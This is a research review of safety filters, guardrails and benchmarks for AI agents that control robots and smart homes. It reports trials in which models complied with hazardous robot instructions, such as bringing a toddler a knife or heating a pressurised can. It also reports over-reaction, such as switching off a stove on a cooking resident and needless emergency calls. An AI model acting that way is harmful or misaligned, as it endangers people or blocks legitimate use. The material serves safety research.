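A twin needs equations for the equipment. Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Agentic Control*, instead used TimesFM, a Google model that forecasts how a series of numbers will continue. They applied it to recorded water levels from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant. If the forecast rises above a critical level, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) proposes three ways to drain the tank. Each has a rate $\mu$, which is negative, and a duration $\delta$. The system injects the proposal into the forecast $\hat{y}_t$ as follows:

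$$\hat{y}'_t = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_t + \mu\,(t+1) & \text{if } t < \delta \\ \hat{y}_t + \mu\,\delta & \text{if } t \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

If the forecast for the next three steps is 990, 1,010 and 1,030 mm, draining 30 mm per step changes it to 960, 950 and 940 mm. The system picks the proposal with the lowest predicted peak.

In 15 trials with simulated attacks, this prevented five breaches of the critical level. With two other kinds of neural network as the forecaster, it prevented four (LSTM) and two (TCN).

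The design also has problems. TimesFM never predicts the effect of draining. The formula subtracts the drained water from the forecast, assuming that the valve opens at once and drains at exactly the requested rate. A breach counts as "prevented" if the adjusted forecast stays below the limit, and no real water moved. Since every permitted rate is negative, every permitted proposal lowers the whole forecast, so the comparison with doing nothing can never reject one as harmful. The researchers report that the system carried out no physically invalid action, but this result comes from fixed limits on the rate and duration, which can be enforced without a forecast.

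One of the three kinds of attack represented a failure of the process, and the other two represented a biased sensor and corrupted readings. In the ten trials of those two kinds, a real tank would not have been filling up, and the system would have drained it because of a false reading.

### Learning the unsafe set from camera images

Some failures are hard to describe with any equation. Whether sweets spill from an open bag depends on how the bag folds, where the robot grips it and how fast it pulls. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, compute an unsafe set for such failures from camera images:

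1. They record a robot's images and actions, including some accidents.
2. They train a world model on the recordings. One part, the encoder, compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state. Another part predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
3. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state. This defines the failure set.
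4. A learning program tries out actions inside the world model. It estimates a value for each latent state, using the reachability equation that applied to the braking robot, and learns a fallback policy that steers away from failure. Latent states with a negative value form the unsafe set.
5. While the robot works, the filter predicts the latent state that the next action will lead to. If its value is at or below a small threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

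Step 4 happens entirely in the model's predictions, so it causes no accidents beyond those in the recordings.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, because they could compute the correct set of unsafe states on a grid. The image-based filter misclassified 2.4% of states, while a similar filter given the car's exact position misclassified 1.9%. In tests from 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided a collision 240 times and the other filter 246 times.

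A second simulation used a robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In 50 runs, the arm knocked over a red block 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, and it completed the task in all the other runs. In one example, the filter placed the scene in the unsafe set at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

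### Skittles and M&Ms

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The team made 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. They deliberately trained one control policy badly. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

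The filter also worked on Skittles bags in new colours. It failed on M&M bags, which are stiffer, and let sweets spill with at least two of the three varieties. With one variety, it intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the rest of the model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

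### Stating the rule with a picture or a sentence

A filter that has learned about spilled sweets offers no protection against a broken glass, so each new rule requires more training. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user supply an image of what the robot must avoid. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, use a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". They trained a single filter per task on several such sentences and tested it in simulation, with camera images as input:

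| Task | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block to a goal | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping up dirt | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

Success in the second task is the share of dirt the robot wiped up. In that task, the filter prevented about one collision in seven, but the robot did almost no cleaning. Some of the drop in success with the filter comes from poor perception. When the filter received exact object positions in the first task, collisions stayed at 46% but success rose to 60%.

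The filter does respond to the sentence. In scenes from the first task, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs when the controller steered towards it, compared with 74% for an object that the sentence did not mention. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether existing vision-language models could replace the people who label failures. They ran 11 models on 250 images of violations and 250 harmless images. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, classified 95.2% of the harmless images correctly but only 56.4% of the violations. Several models classified almost every image as harmless.

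### A predictive guardrail for text-based agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to the many agents that receive text instead of images. Its guardrail is a small language model (Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters) that learned by trial and error in a simulator. The guardrail estimates whether failure can still be avoided after an action, and if not, it supplies a different action.

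In the main test, an agent reads a description of a car's position and nearby obstacles, then chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers compared several systems as drivers:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Predictive guardrail, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
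| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

They also tested guardrails that step in only when another agent is about to make a mistake. One stopped when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and a real car at speed can't stop instantly. Adding a good recovery policy made little difference, because the guardrail had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then it was usually too late to steer away.

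Looking ahead helped in a shopping test that involved no physics. The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items, so removing a cheap item could make success impossible. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, while an ordinary Llama model the same size as the guardrail succeeded with five.

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, or from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent. The researchers gave the guardrail the correct steering action, so the test measured the guardrail's ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to predict results.

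The guardrail rejected only 1% of safe actions, meaning those after which the best possible recovery would still have worked. But it approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not save the car, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

### Why failures are scarce in the data

When the result is irreversible, approving a bad action is a more serious error than rejecting a good one. Learned models are prone to this error because their training data contains few failures. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model's training recordings must include unsafe behaviour. They could spill sweets 150 times because sweets are cheap and easy to sweep up. If a pill dispenser released a double dose once in 10,000 doses, collecting 150 examples would take 1.5 million doses, or about a thousand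 years in a home that uses four a day. Researchers also cannot stage such failures in an occupied home.

A world model trained without examples of a failure may predict a good outcome and give no sign that the prediction is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training recordings never showed the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car vanished and reappeared somewhere safe. A safety filter that relies on this prediction will approve the drive.

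The encoder can also lose information the classifier needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder can predict the next latent state well while keeping only features irrelevant to control. For example, an encoder for the tank might discard the faint line of the water surface because it changes little of the image. A classifier that receives only the latent state could not then recover the water level. Designers can include safety labels in the world model's training or train a separate encoder on them, but both need examples of failure.

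### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues address the problem by adding unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where the recordings are sparse. The method removes the variation that the networks estimate to be random and treats the rest as a measure of missing knowledge. If this measure exceeds a threshold, the predicted state counts as a failure. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar states in advance, just as it does from known failures.

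The researchers set the threshold by measuring the disagreement on recordings they held back from training and choosing a level that few of those recordings exceed. This technique, conformal prediction, limits the rate of false alarms in situations like those in the recordings. It does not guarantee how many real dangers the filter will detect.

In one test, the recordings contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The resulting filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it recognised 98% of safe states but only 43% of unsafe ones. With the threshold lowered by 0.3, it recognised 96% of unsafe states, up from 95%, but wrongly rejected 15% of safe ones, up from 7%.

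Examples of failure still helped in a harder task, where a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. With a filter that had learned only from successful runs and treated everything else as unfamiliar, 28% of runs failed, compared with 20% when the filter had also learned from failures. The team also tested the method on a real Jenga tower, which collapsed in 90 of the 720 recordings. They replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought the tower down, and fewer ended in collapse with the new filter than with the earlier one.

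Disagreement among networks is still an imperfect warning, because several networks can make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues also note that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

### Failures made in a simulator

Tabbara and colleagues generated 5,000 simulated runs to test the vision-language models, and 88.6% of the runs contained a violation. The predictive guardrail for text-based agents also depends on a simulator, but Pandya and colleagues note that many domains where agents work have no simulator that reliably reports harm.

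A filter trained in simulation may not work as well on real equipment. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, trained filters to keep a walking robot from bumping into bins. With a camera-only filter, the robot collided in 30% of simulated runs and in eight of ten real ones. However, the real runs were harder. Without a filter, the robot hit the bin in all of them, compared with 49% in simulation. After further training on 157 recordings from the real robot, collisions fell from eight in ten to five with the camera-only filter, and from two in ten to one with a filter that also used lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

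In Li's further training, a near miss was as useful as a collision, because the lidar recorded the distance to the nearest obstacle and any distance under one metre counted as unsafe. The same approach would work for the tank, where a high water level can stand in for a flood. It is less helpful for a pill dispenser, because no measurement shows that the dispenser almost released a second dose.

### The price of a cautious filter

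The block-pulling task shows what extra caution costs. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions with each filter:

| Filter | Failures | Unfinished tasks | Steps where the filter took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

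Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe prevented 100 failures per 1,000 runs and left 70 more tasks unfinished. The cruder measure, which does not separate missing knowledge from chance, prevented another 20 failures but left another 200 tasks unfinished, or ten for each additional failure prevented. That would not be worthwhile to avoid displacing a block that somebody can put back, but it could be to avoid a flood, provided that leaving the task unfinished does no harm. The last column overstates the number of needless refusals because some of the interventions were necessary.

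A simpler form of caution is to step in earlier. Users can make the filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) do this by adjusting its safety threshold, but small changes to such thresholds can have large effects. In the test with the green and red blocks, Nakamura and colleagues also tried an older method that blocks an action when its estimated risk exceeds a limit. Over 50 runs, lowering that limit from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced failures from 28% to 22% but raised unfinished tasks from 4% to 70%.

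This drawback arises partly because the filters above replace the agent's action completely with one from the fallback policy. The method in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) instead adjusts the action gradually, like the barrier functions for the braking robot. Value functions learned in the usual way do not suit gradual adjustment, so the method trains them differently. In tests that included a real robot arm, it doubled the rate of completed tasks compared with filters that switch abruptly.

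## Tests in simulation, and the same tests on real equipment

Most of the experiments in the last two sections ran in simulators, where a fire or a flood does no real damage and every trial starts from a fresh copy of the home. The results apply to a real home only if the simulator represents what matters there and if actions that pass in simulation also work on real devices. Researchers have built many simulated homes for agents but have seldom repeated their tests on real equipment.

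### What the simulated homes contain

*SMH-Bench* has 1,100 tasks and the simplest model of physical state. Its simulator stores a home as a structured list of rooms, devices and attributes, such as a lamp's brightness. A valid command changes the attributes of the device that receives it, and an invalid one changes nothing. At the end of each task, software compares the attributes with the goal and checks that the agent left all other devices alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 13 AI models, with an average of 85.2%, but it completed only 64% of the tasks that involve automations.

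A simulator of this kind represents little besides device state. It could record a valve as open for a week without simulating any spill.

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, add physical effects that build up over time. Their benchmark has 600 episodes with 17 types of device. Every tenth of a second, the simulator updates the temperature, light, humidity and air quality in each room. For all of these except light, it first adds up the effects $\Delta x_i$ of the active devices and then lets the result drift back towards the room's normal value $b$:

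$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_i \Delta x_i \qquad\qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \alpha\,\Delta t\,(b - \tilde{x})$$

For temperature, $\alpha$ is 0.0002 per second, which gives a time constant of 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, compared with ten hours in the thermostat equations for the example home. SimuHome describes its equations as meant for evaluating agents, not for simulating a building accurately, and anyone can change the constants.

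SimuHome's omissions matter more than its constants. It has no window that lets heat out, although its designers explain how to add one, so the heater and window from the earlier example could not interfere with each other. None of its 17 device types is a lock, a water valve or a pill dispenser. It has a freezer but does not model the condition of the food, so an agent cannot spoil any.

GPT-5.1 scored highest of the 18 models, at about 77% over all episodes. Scheduling was the hardest part, partly because the simulator, like real platforms, confirms a schedule without checking whether its commands will work. When asked to review its own schedules, GPT-4.1 corrected at most 18.5% of its errors in one category and none in another. When the system immediately reported that a scheduled command had failed, GPT-4.1 recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. Such a report helps when a lamp fails to switch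 on, but it would come too late for an irreversible action.

### A pan that catches fire

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a robot, networked devices, cameras, residents and hazards into one simulated house. The benchmark has only 20 tasks, but several begin with the same alert. A smoke alarm may come from an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident who is cooking or a faulty sensor, and the agent has to find out which.

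The overheating pan has a true point of no return, because once it ignites it keeps burning even with the burner off. It ignites 170 seconds after the alarm unless the agent switches off the burner. In the model, the pan starts to cool as soon as the burner is off, so the agent can prevent the fire until just before ignition. A real electric burner stays hot for a while after it is switched off, so the point of no return would come earlier, as it did for the tank with the slow valve.

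A monitor checks temporal-logic rules after every step. In the pan task, it keeps checking after the agent stops, so an agent that walks away from a heating pan fails when the pan ignites.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the six models. It passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs and scored 61.9% with the five task families weighted equally. Across all models, 122 of 240 episodes failed. In 42 of the failures, the agent did something the task forbade, such as calling the emergency services for a false alarm, and in 16 it missed a required intervention.

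ElMallah and colleagues describe this as over-reaction. Astra switched off the stove within 0.6 simulated seconds of the alarm, before it had taken a single image, both when the pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. The second case counts as a failure, because the robot had time to look first. But the benchmark gives the same score to an interrupted meal and a burning kitchen, and somebody can turn a stove back on. If looking first were risky, Astra's order of actions would be the right one. (A needless emergency call is harder to defend, since nobody gets the fire crew's time back.)

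In the pan task, there was enough time to look before acting. Claude Sonnet 5 always took an image before it intervened. Its median delay was 22.7 simulated seconds and its median thinking time was 39.4 seconds, so it typically needed about a minute of the 170 seconds available. In the leak task, the same minute would put 40 litres on the floor.

Most of these results come from a single home. When the researchers ran the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B in ten other simulated homes, it passed 42.0% of the tasks, compared with 60.3% for the same mix of tasks in the main home. It took no forbidden actions in the main comparison of six models, but it took them in 15 episodes in the ten other homes, and it switched off the stove on a cooking resident in seven of the eight homes that included that task. If changing the floor plan within one simulator has this much effect, a score from one simulated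 home is weak evidence of how a model would perform in a particular real one.

SafeAgentBench and IS-Bench, two older benchmarks for household robots, have no networked devices. According to ElMallah and colleagues, SafeAgentBench contains 450 hazardous instructions and 300 safe ones, and a filter that stopped unsafe steps also blocked many safe tasks. In IS-Bench, the agent's own actions create the hazard during an ordinary chore. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 81.3% of the IS-Bench tasks but only 33.8% safely.

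### Whether the clock runs while the agent thinks

The simulators also differ in what happens to the home between the agent's actions:

| | SMH-Bench | SimuHome | HomeLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes besides device settings | Nothing | Conditions in each room | Fires, smoke, leaks, people and a robot |
| The home while the agent thinks | Stands still | Keeps running by default | Stands still |

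HomeLoop pauses while a model thinks, so that a busy server does not lower the model's score. To estimate the effect of this pause, ElMallah and colleagues replayed the episodes with the models' thinking time added, and one result changed. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had shut off the water main in time, but in the replay the leak passed its 60-litre limit first. At 40 litres a minute, the leak reaches that limit in 90 seconds, and the model's median thinking time before responding to an alarm was 88.7 seconds. The replay kept all actions the same, although an agent that found more water on the floor might have acted differently.

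The effect can be much larger. HAZARD is a simulator in which fire, flood or wind spreads while an agent rescues objects, and its original version also pauses while the agent thinks. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) converted each second of thinking into simulated time. GPT-4 had been the strongest agent in the paused version, but without the pauses it did worse on average than a set of fixed rules. They propose an agent that first acts on a quick reflex while the language model reconsiders in the background. Du and Chan use the same idea when they place a slow model above a fast controller.

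If a robot can fall over while a model is deciding what to do, the test is possible only when the simulator can be paused. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic in which language models controlled several simulated robots and a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. Driving a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 decisions a second, but the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between calls and treated the results as an upper bound.

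Even so, no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, and the best one completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks when it moved a robot arm directly. The models did far better when they steered a controller that could already walk. Berman and colleagues expect a smaller gap between paused and real-time results for a fixed arm, because it does not fall over during a pause.

These results date from July 2026, and progress since then has been fast. In December, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cited tests in which GPT-6 Astra beat specialised robot models at handling objects.

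When a simulator has a running clock, a correct action can also look wrong if it is checked too early. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 often told a light to fade to its new level over two or three seconds, and the simulator checked the level immediately. When the simulator waited three seconds before checking, GPT-4.1's success rate on one category of requests rose from 44% to 62%, even though its commands were the same.

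### Testing a simulator's passes in a real room

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured how often a pass in simulation fails on real devices. They call such a case a false clearance. If $V_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's verdict on a scenario and $V_{\text{real}}$ the verdict on the real equipment, the risk of false clearance is

$$\mathrm{FCR} = \Pr\,[\,V_{\text{real}} = \text{fail} \mid V_{\text{sim}} = \text{pass}\,]$$

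The formula counts only scenarios that passed in simulation. This suits a safety check that rehearses actions on a digital twin, because a failed rehearsal would have stopped the action anyway. The researchers record either verdict as "abstain" when evidence is missing. They leave abstentions out of the rate but report their number, so that nobody can improve a score by discarding difficult cases.

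The main experiment compared SimuHome with a real home that ran on Home Assistant:

1. A fixed script sent the same "on" and "off" commands to a simulated light and a real one.
2. Before each session, a camera had to show that it could tell the two states apart. It qualified only if the brightness of "on" and "off" differed by at least 10 units and by at least 20 times the usual variation between frames.
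3. After a set delay, which could be as short as 0.05 seconds, software read the light's recorded state and the camera measured its brightness.
4. The researchers compared each simulated verdict with the real one, separately for each question they had asked.

SimuHome passed all 240 trials on all four questions. The real home gave these results:

| Question | Failures out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Has the record changed by the time the system reports completion? | 240 |
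| Has the record changed after the delay? | 20 |
| Can the camera see the change after the delay? | 42 |
| Is the light in the right state once it has settled? | 0 |

All 42 failures on camera followed "off" commands and occurred at delays of up to a quarter of a second, while the light was still dimming. The record was wrong only at the shortest delay, so for a fraction of a second the device state was already "off" while the room was still lit.

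The result is less alarming than "42 out of 240" sounds, because the share depends on the delays the researchers chose and would have been lower if they had tested fewer short ones. A lamp that stays on for another quarter of a second is harmless, and a system like ADF-EA, which requires several readings one second apart, would have waited long enough. But the door lock in the experiments by Sengupta and colleagues took up to 9.8 seconds to respond, and an agent that reads "locked" too early may tell the resident it is safe to leave before the door has locked.

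With no failures in 240 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 80 (at 95% confidence, and only for these two lights). That rate would be excellent for a lamp, but a dispenser that gives four doses a day would fail about every 20 days.

Some mismatches in the same home lasted longer than a moment. After somebody switched a television on by other means, the system's record of it stayed wrong for more than two and a half minutes. A door sensor recorded 85 changes when the door had opened and closed 20 times, which should have produced 40. A safety rule that counts how often the front door opens would have counted about twice the true number.

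Zhan and colleagues also let language-model agents choose the commands. With an agent that plans before acting, the camera showed 12 failures in 32 trials at short delays and again none after settling. Another agent, running on a small local model, carried out the intended action in 23 of 32 trials. In the other nine it did something else or nothing, so there was no matching pair to compare. With a stronger model and service, the same agent software carried out the intended action every time.

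### Predicting which passes will fail

If false clearances follow a pattern, a check could learn which passes to distrust. SimVerity sorts trials into classes by the question asked, the direction of the command, its timing and the type of device path. If $k$ of $n$ passes in a class failed on the real equipment, the predicted risk for that class is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{n + 1}$$

This gives 41% for 4 failures in 10 and 4.5%, instead of zero, for none in 10, which is a sensible allowance for a small sample.

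The researchers fixed these predictions and then tested them on a path they had never measured physically, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. Here the passes came from Home Assistant running virtual devices. They scored each method by the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better:

| Method | First test (36 trials) | Second test (96 trials) |
|---|---|---|
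| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| SimVerity's classes | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Table of each device's measured delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

Trusting the simulated pass was the worst method in both tests. Neither of the other two methods did better in both. The simple table of delays did worse than the other method in the first test, when daylight varied, and better in the second, when the researchers controlled the light in the room with curtains. The researchers hypothesize that a table works best while conditions stay the same. All the trials took place in one home.

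### Why a second simulator did not help

One possible safeguard is to run every action through two simulators and trust only those that pass in both. The researchers tried this on 160 of the trials, using S5-HES, another public home simulator, as the second. The two simulators agreed on every case that both could assess. S5-HES works in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not assess the 40 trials with a delay of 0.05 seconds. It passed the other 120, but the camera had shown failures in 21 of those.

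Requiring SimuHome and S5-HES to agree lowered the rate of false clearance from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because S5-HES gave no verdict on a quarter of the trials. S5-HES detected no failure that SimuHome had missed. Neither simulator represents how a particular lamp dims or how its software reports the change, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Two further sites, an office and a second home, produced no false clearances in 200 trials. There the software changed a relay's record only after the device confirmed the command, so the record could not change before the relay did. Elsewhere in the second home, the researchers measured records changing 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device did, which is the "optimistic" updating that Home Assistant's documentation describes. This difference within one home shows that the reporting method can matter more than the building.

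However, the results from the two sites provide no evidence about the failure that was most common in the first home. The cameras there could not time events shorter than a second, so the researchers did not judge whether the light had visibly changed at short delays. The zeros cover only the completion report, the record and the settled state.

Zhan and colleagues' motivating example is a routine that switches off a space heater's plug when the car leaves. They tested with lights and sensors instead of dangerous equipment, because nobody can safely stage a case where the system wrongly reports that a real burner is safe.

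### RoboHarm: the same instructions in chat, in simulation and on a robot

Other experiments test what an agent will command, rather than whether equipment carries out its commands as in the trials above. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve released RoboHarm, in which three AI models controlled a real two-armed robot. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that each model received five hazardous instructions 20 times. One instruction was to use a knife on an object that turned out to be a doll. The others involved pressure, electricity, a battery or household chemicals, and did not mention the danger.

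| Model | Trials | Safety refusals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 6 |

Fable refused the task involving the doll all 20 times and refused no other task. MolmoAct2, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, has no way to refuse in words. It did little harm because it was clumsy. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, a press report by Downing (2026), takes its headline figure from Astra alone.

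A follow-up in October is more useful for judging simulators, because it varied the setting and kept the tasks the same. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, built a matching simulation of the robot and ran six models on both, with 864 trials on the real one:

| Setting | Share refused |
|---|---|
| The user asks for instructions in text | 72% |
| Simulation, model sets the position of the gripper | 19% |
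| Real robot, model sets the position of the gripper | 18% |
| Simulation, model sets the angles of the joints | 31% |
| Real robot, model sets the angles of the joints | 41% |

(Only three of the models took part in the trials with joint angles.)

Simulated refusal rates were close to the real ones, at least with gripper control, while the text results were far from the real ones. This is compatible with SimVerity, because a simulator may predict an agent's decisions better than their effects. A refusal depends on the instruction and the camera image, which a simulator can reproduce fairly well, but whether a lamp is dark after 0.1 seconds depends on the lamp itself.

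The largest difference between the simulated and real tests was in the trials with a toaster. When Astra controlled the joints of the real robot, it refused half of these trials because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. It never refused for this reason in simulation.

The transcripts show that refusals were rare because some models misidentified the object and others identified it but did not work out what would follow. Fable read the warning labels on the chemicals in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in 18 of those. Models agreed to heat a pressurised can in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models name these hazards when asked in text. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came after the robot had started to move. The models seem to consider harm only once, at the start, which is a problem when the irreversible step comes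 last.

Sun and colleagues used one wording per task and had a language model label the simulated results, but larger sets of simulated scenes show the same pattern. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve language-model agents in 91 hazardous household scenes. Ten of them judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked directly, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes when they controlled the robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed six scenarios to provoke failures in Claude models. The models were almost always safe in text, but in simulation Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. This mostly shows how poorly such models can understand a scene they have to act in.

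The software around the model causes part of the problem. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examines a widely used control loop whose safety checks only limit the robot's range and speed. The loop lets the model give up on a goal it cannot achieve, but gives it no way to refuse one it should not pursue. The paper adds one more call, in which the same model considers the harm.

*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) places three gates around the agent. A separate decision model reviews the task, then each action, and finally each irreversible operation, using the current camera image. Huang tested this on 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. The gates reduced harm with all six language models and preserved most of their ability to complete tasks. Reviewing irreversible steps separately addresses the problem of checking only at the start. However, the gates still rely on a model's judgment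 of an image, which does not show whether a can is under pressure or a wire is live.

### Why irreversible outcomes are missing from the trials

The designs support different conclusions, and none of them includes a real irreversible accident:

| Design | What a good result shows | Worst real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Structured home state (SMH-Bench) | The agent chose the right devices and settings | None |
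| Simulated physics and hazards (SimuHome, HomeLoop) | The agent's actions end well in the modelled home | None |
| Matched trials (SimVerity) | A simulated pass holds for one device after one delay | A light stays on too long |
| Robot trials with props (RoboHarm) | The model refuses a harmful instruction | Damaged props |

Experimenters avoid causing real irreversible harm because it is dangerous, but also because measuring a rate requires repeating a trial from the same starting point, which an irreversible action prevents. They therefore have to use a substitute for either the harm or the thing harmed. Popular AI notes that RoboHarm's surviving documentation does not fully establish which appliances had power or what the containers held. The trials are therefore good evidence of what the models attempted, but weak evidence of what would have happened as a result.

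The number of trials needed is another obstacle. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 trials requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A lamp can complete that many in a few days, but if each trial leaves a freezer without power for ten hours, 3,000 trials on one freezer would take more than three years, plus the time to refreeze the contents after each trial.

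The choice of stand-in for a dangerous device affects which results carry over to it. SimVerity used a light in place of a burner, which removed the danger but also changed the device. A light goes dark within a second, while a burner stays hot for minutes, so the method carries over to burners but the measured delays do not. A better test keeps the device and makes its contents harmless. A pill dispenser full of sweets can still jam, lose a reply or release two at once, and an experimenter can put the sweets back and repeat the trial thousands of times. An experimenter can similarly let a tank overflow into a shower tray. The front door has no such substitute, because the lock works the same way in every trial and the harm depends on who is outside.

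## What deployed systems and their operators show

On 16 September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, a service that lets outside AI agents control a Google Home but not unlock the front door. (MCP, or Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.) Google has no physical model of each customer's home, so it had to decide in advance which commands to withhold. Factory operators and robotaxi companies have faced the same problem for longer, and some of their solutions have failed publicly.

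### What Google allows and what it blocks

According to Google's announcement, a connected agent can interact with all the devices in the home and read their event history. It can summarise camera footage, count the week's loads of laundry or manage devices for the user. Google limits how often an agent can act and prohibits "sensitive actions like unlocking doors", but gives no other example of a prohibited action. It also warns that an agent may behave in unexpected or undesired ways.

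*Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service is open only to US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan. They have to create a cloud project and configure login credentials before an agent can connect, so the first users are probably few and technically skilled.

The main advantage of the ban on unlocking is that it doesn't require knowing who is outside, which the platform has no reliable way to find out. But the ban also prevents an agent from letting in an expected carer.

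The same approach works badly for a smart plug, because switching it off is harmless if it powers a lamp but can spoil food if it powers a freezer. Limiting the number of commands doesn't help, because a single command can spoil the food. A limit of one command a minute would also let a pill dispenser release a double dose within two minutes.

An agent may also be able to produce the effect of a banned command indirectly. Suppose a resident has an automation that unlocks the door whenever the home's mode changes to "someone is in". An agent that can change the mode can unlock the door without sending "unlock", unless the platform also blocks automations that agents trigger.

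Google has stricter rules for agents than it has had for people and ordinary apps. Its *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* required a second verification by the user before a voice command could leave a device unprotected, for example by unlocking a door, but developers could let users opt out. According to Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*, apps from other companies must pass a certification before they can request access to locks.

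Home Assistant's instructions for use with Google Assistant, quoted in the forum post *Nabu Casa Alexa secure entities*, require a spoken PIN to open a lock or garage door but not to close or lock one. This rule is mainly a defence against intruders, whereas the physical danger from a garage door comes when it closes, as in SafeHome's example of the robotic bin. The PIN also works only because it shows that a person who knows it wants the door open now, and it no longer shows this if the resident gives it to an agent.

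### Home Assistant leaves the limits to the resident

Home Assistant also lets agents connect through MCP, but gives them wider access. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* explains that the main connection offers an agent every set of tools by default, including any that the resident's other software adds later. One set, which requires an administrator account, lets an agent read all logs and perform any action. A narrower set, "Device control", covers only the devices that the resident has exposed to the voice assistant.

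| | Google Home MCP | Home Assistant, default | Home Assistant, "Device control" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices an agent can reach | All | All | Those the resident has exposed |
| Unlocking the front door | Blocked by Google | Allowed | Allowed if the resident has exposed the lock |

The read-only option is off by default and applies only to the main connection. Each set of tools also has its own address, where the option has no effect, so a resident who turns on "read-only" but gives the agent one of those addresses has not restricted it. Some agents add their own safeguards. Claude, for example, asks the user for permission before it calls a tool.

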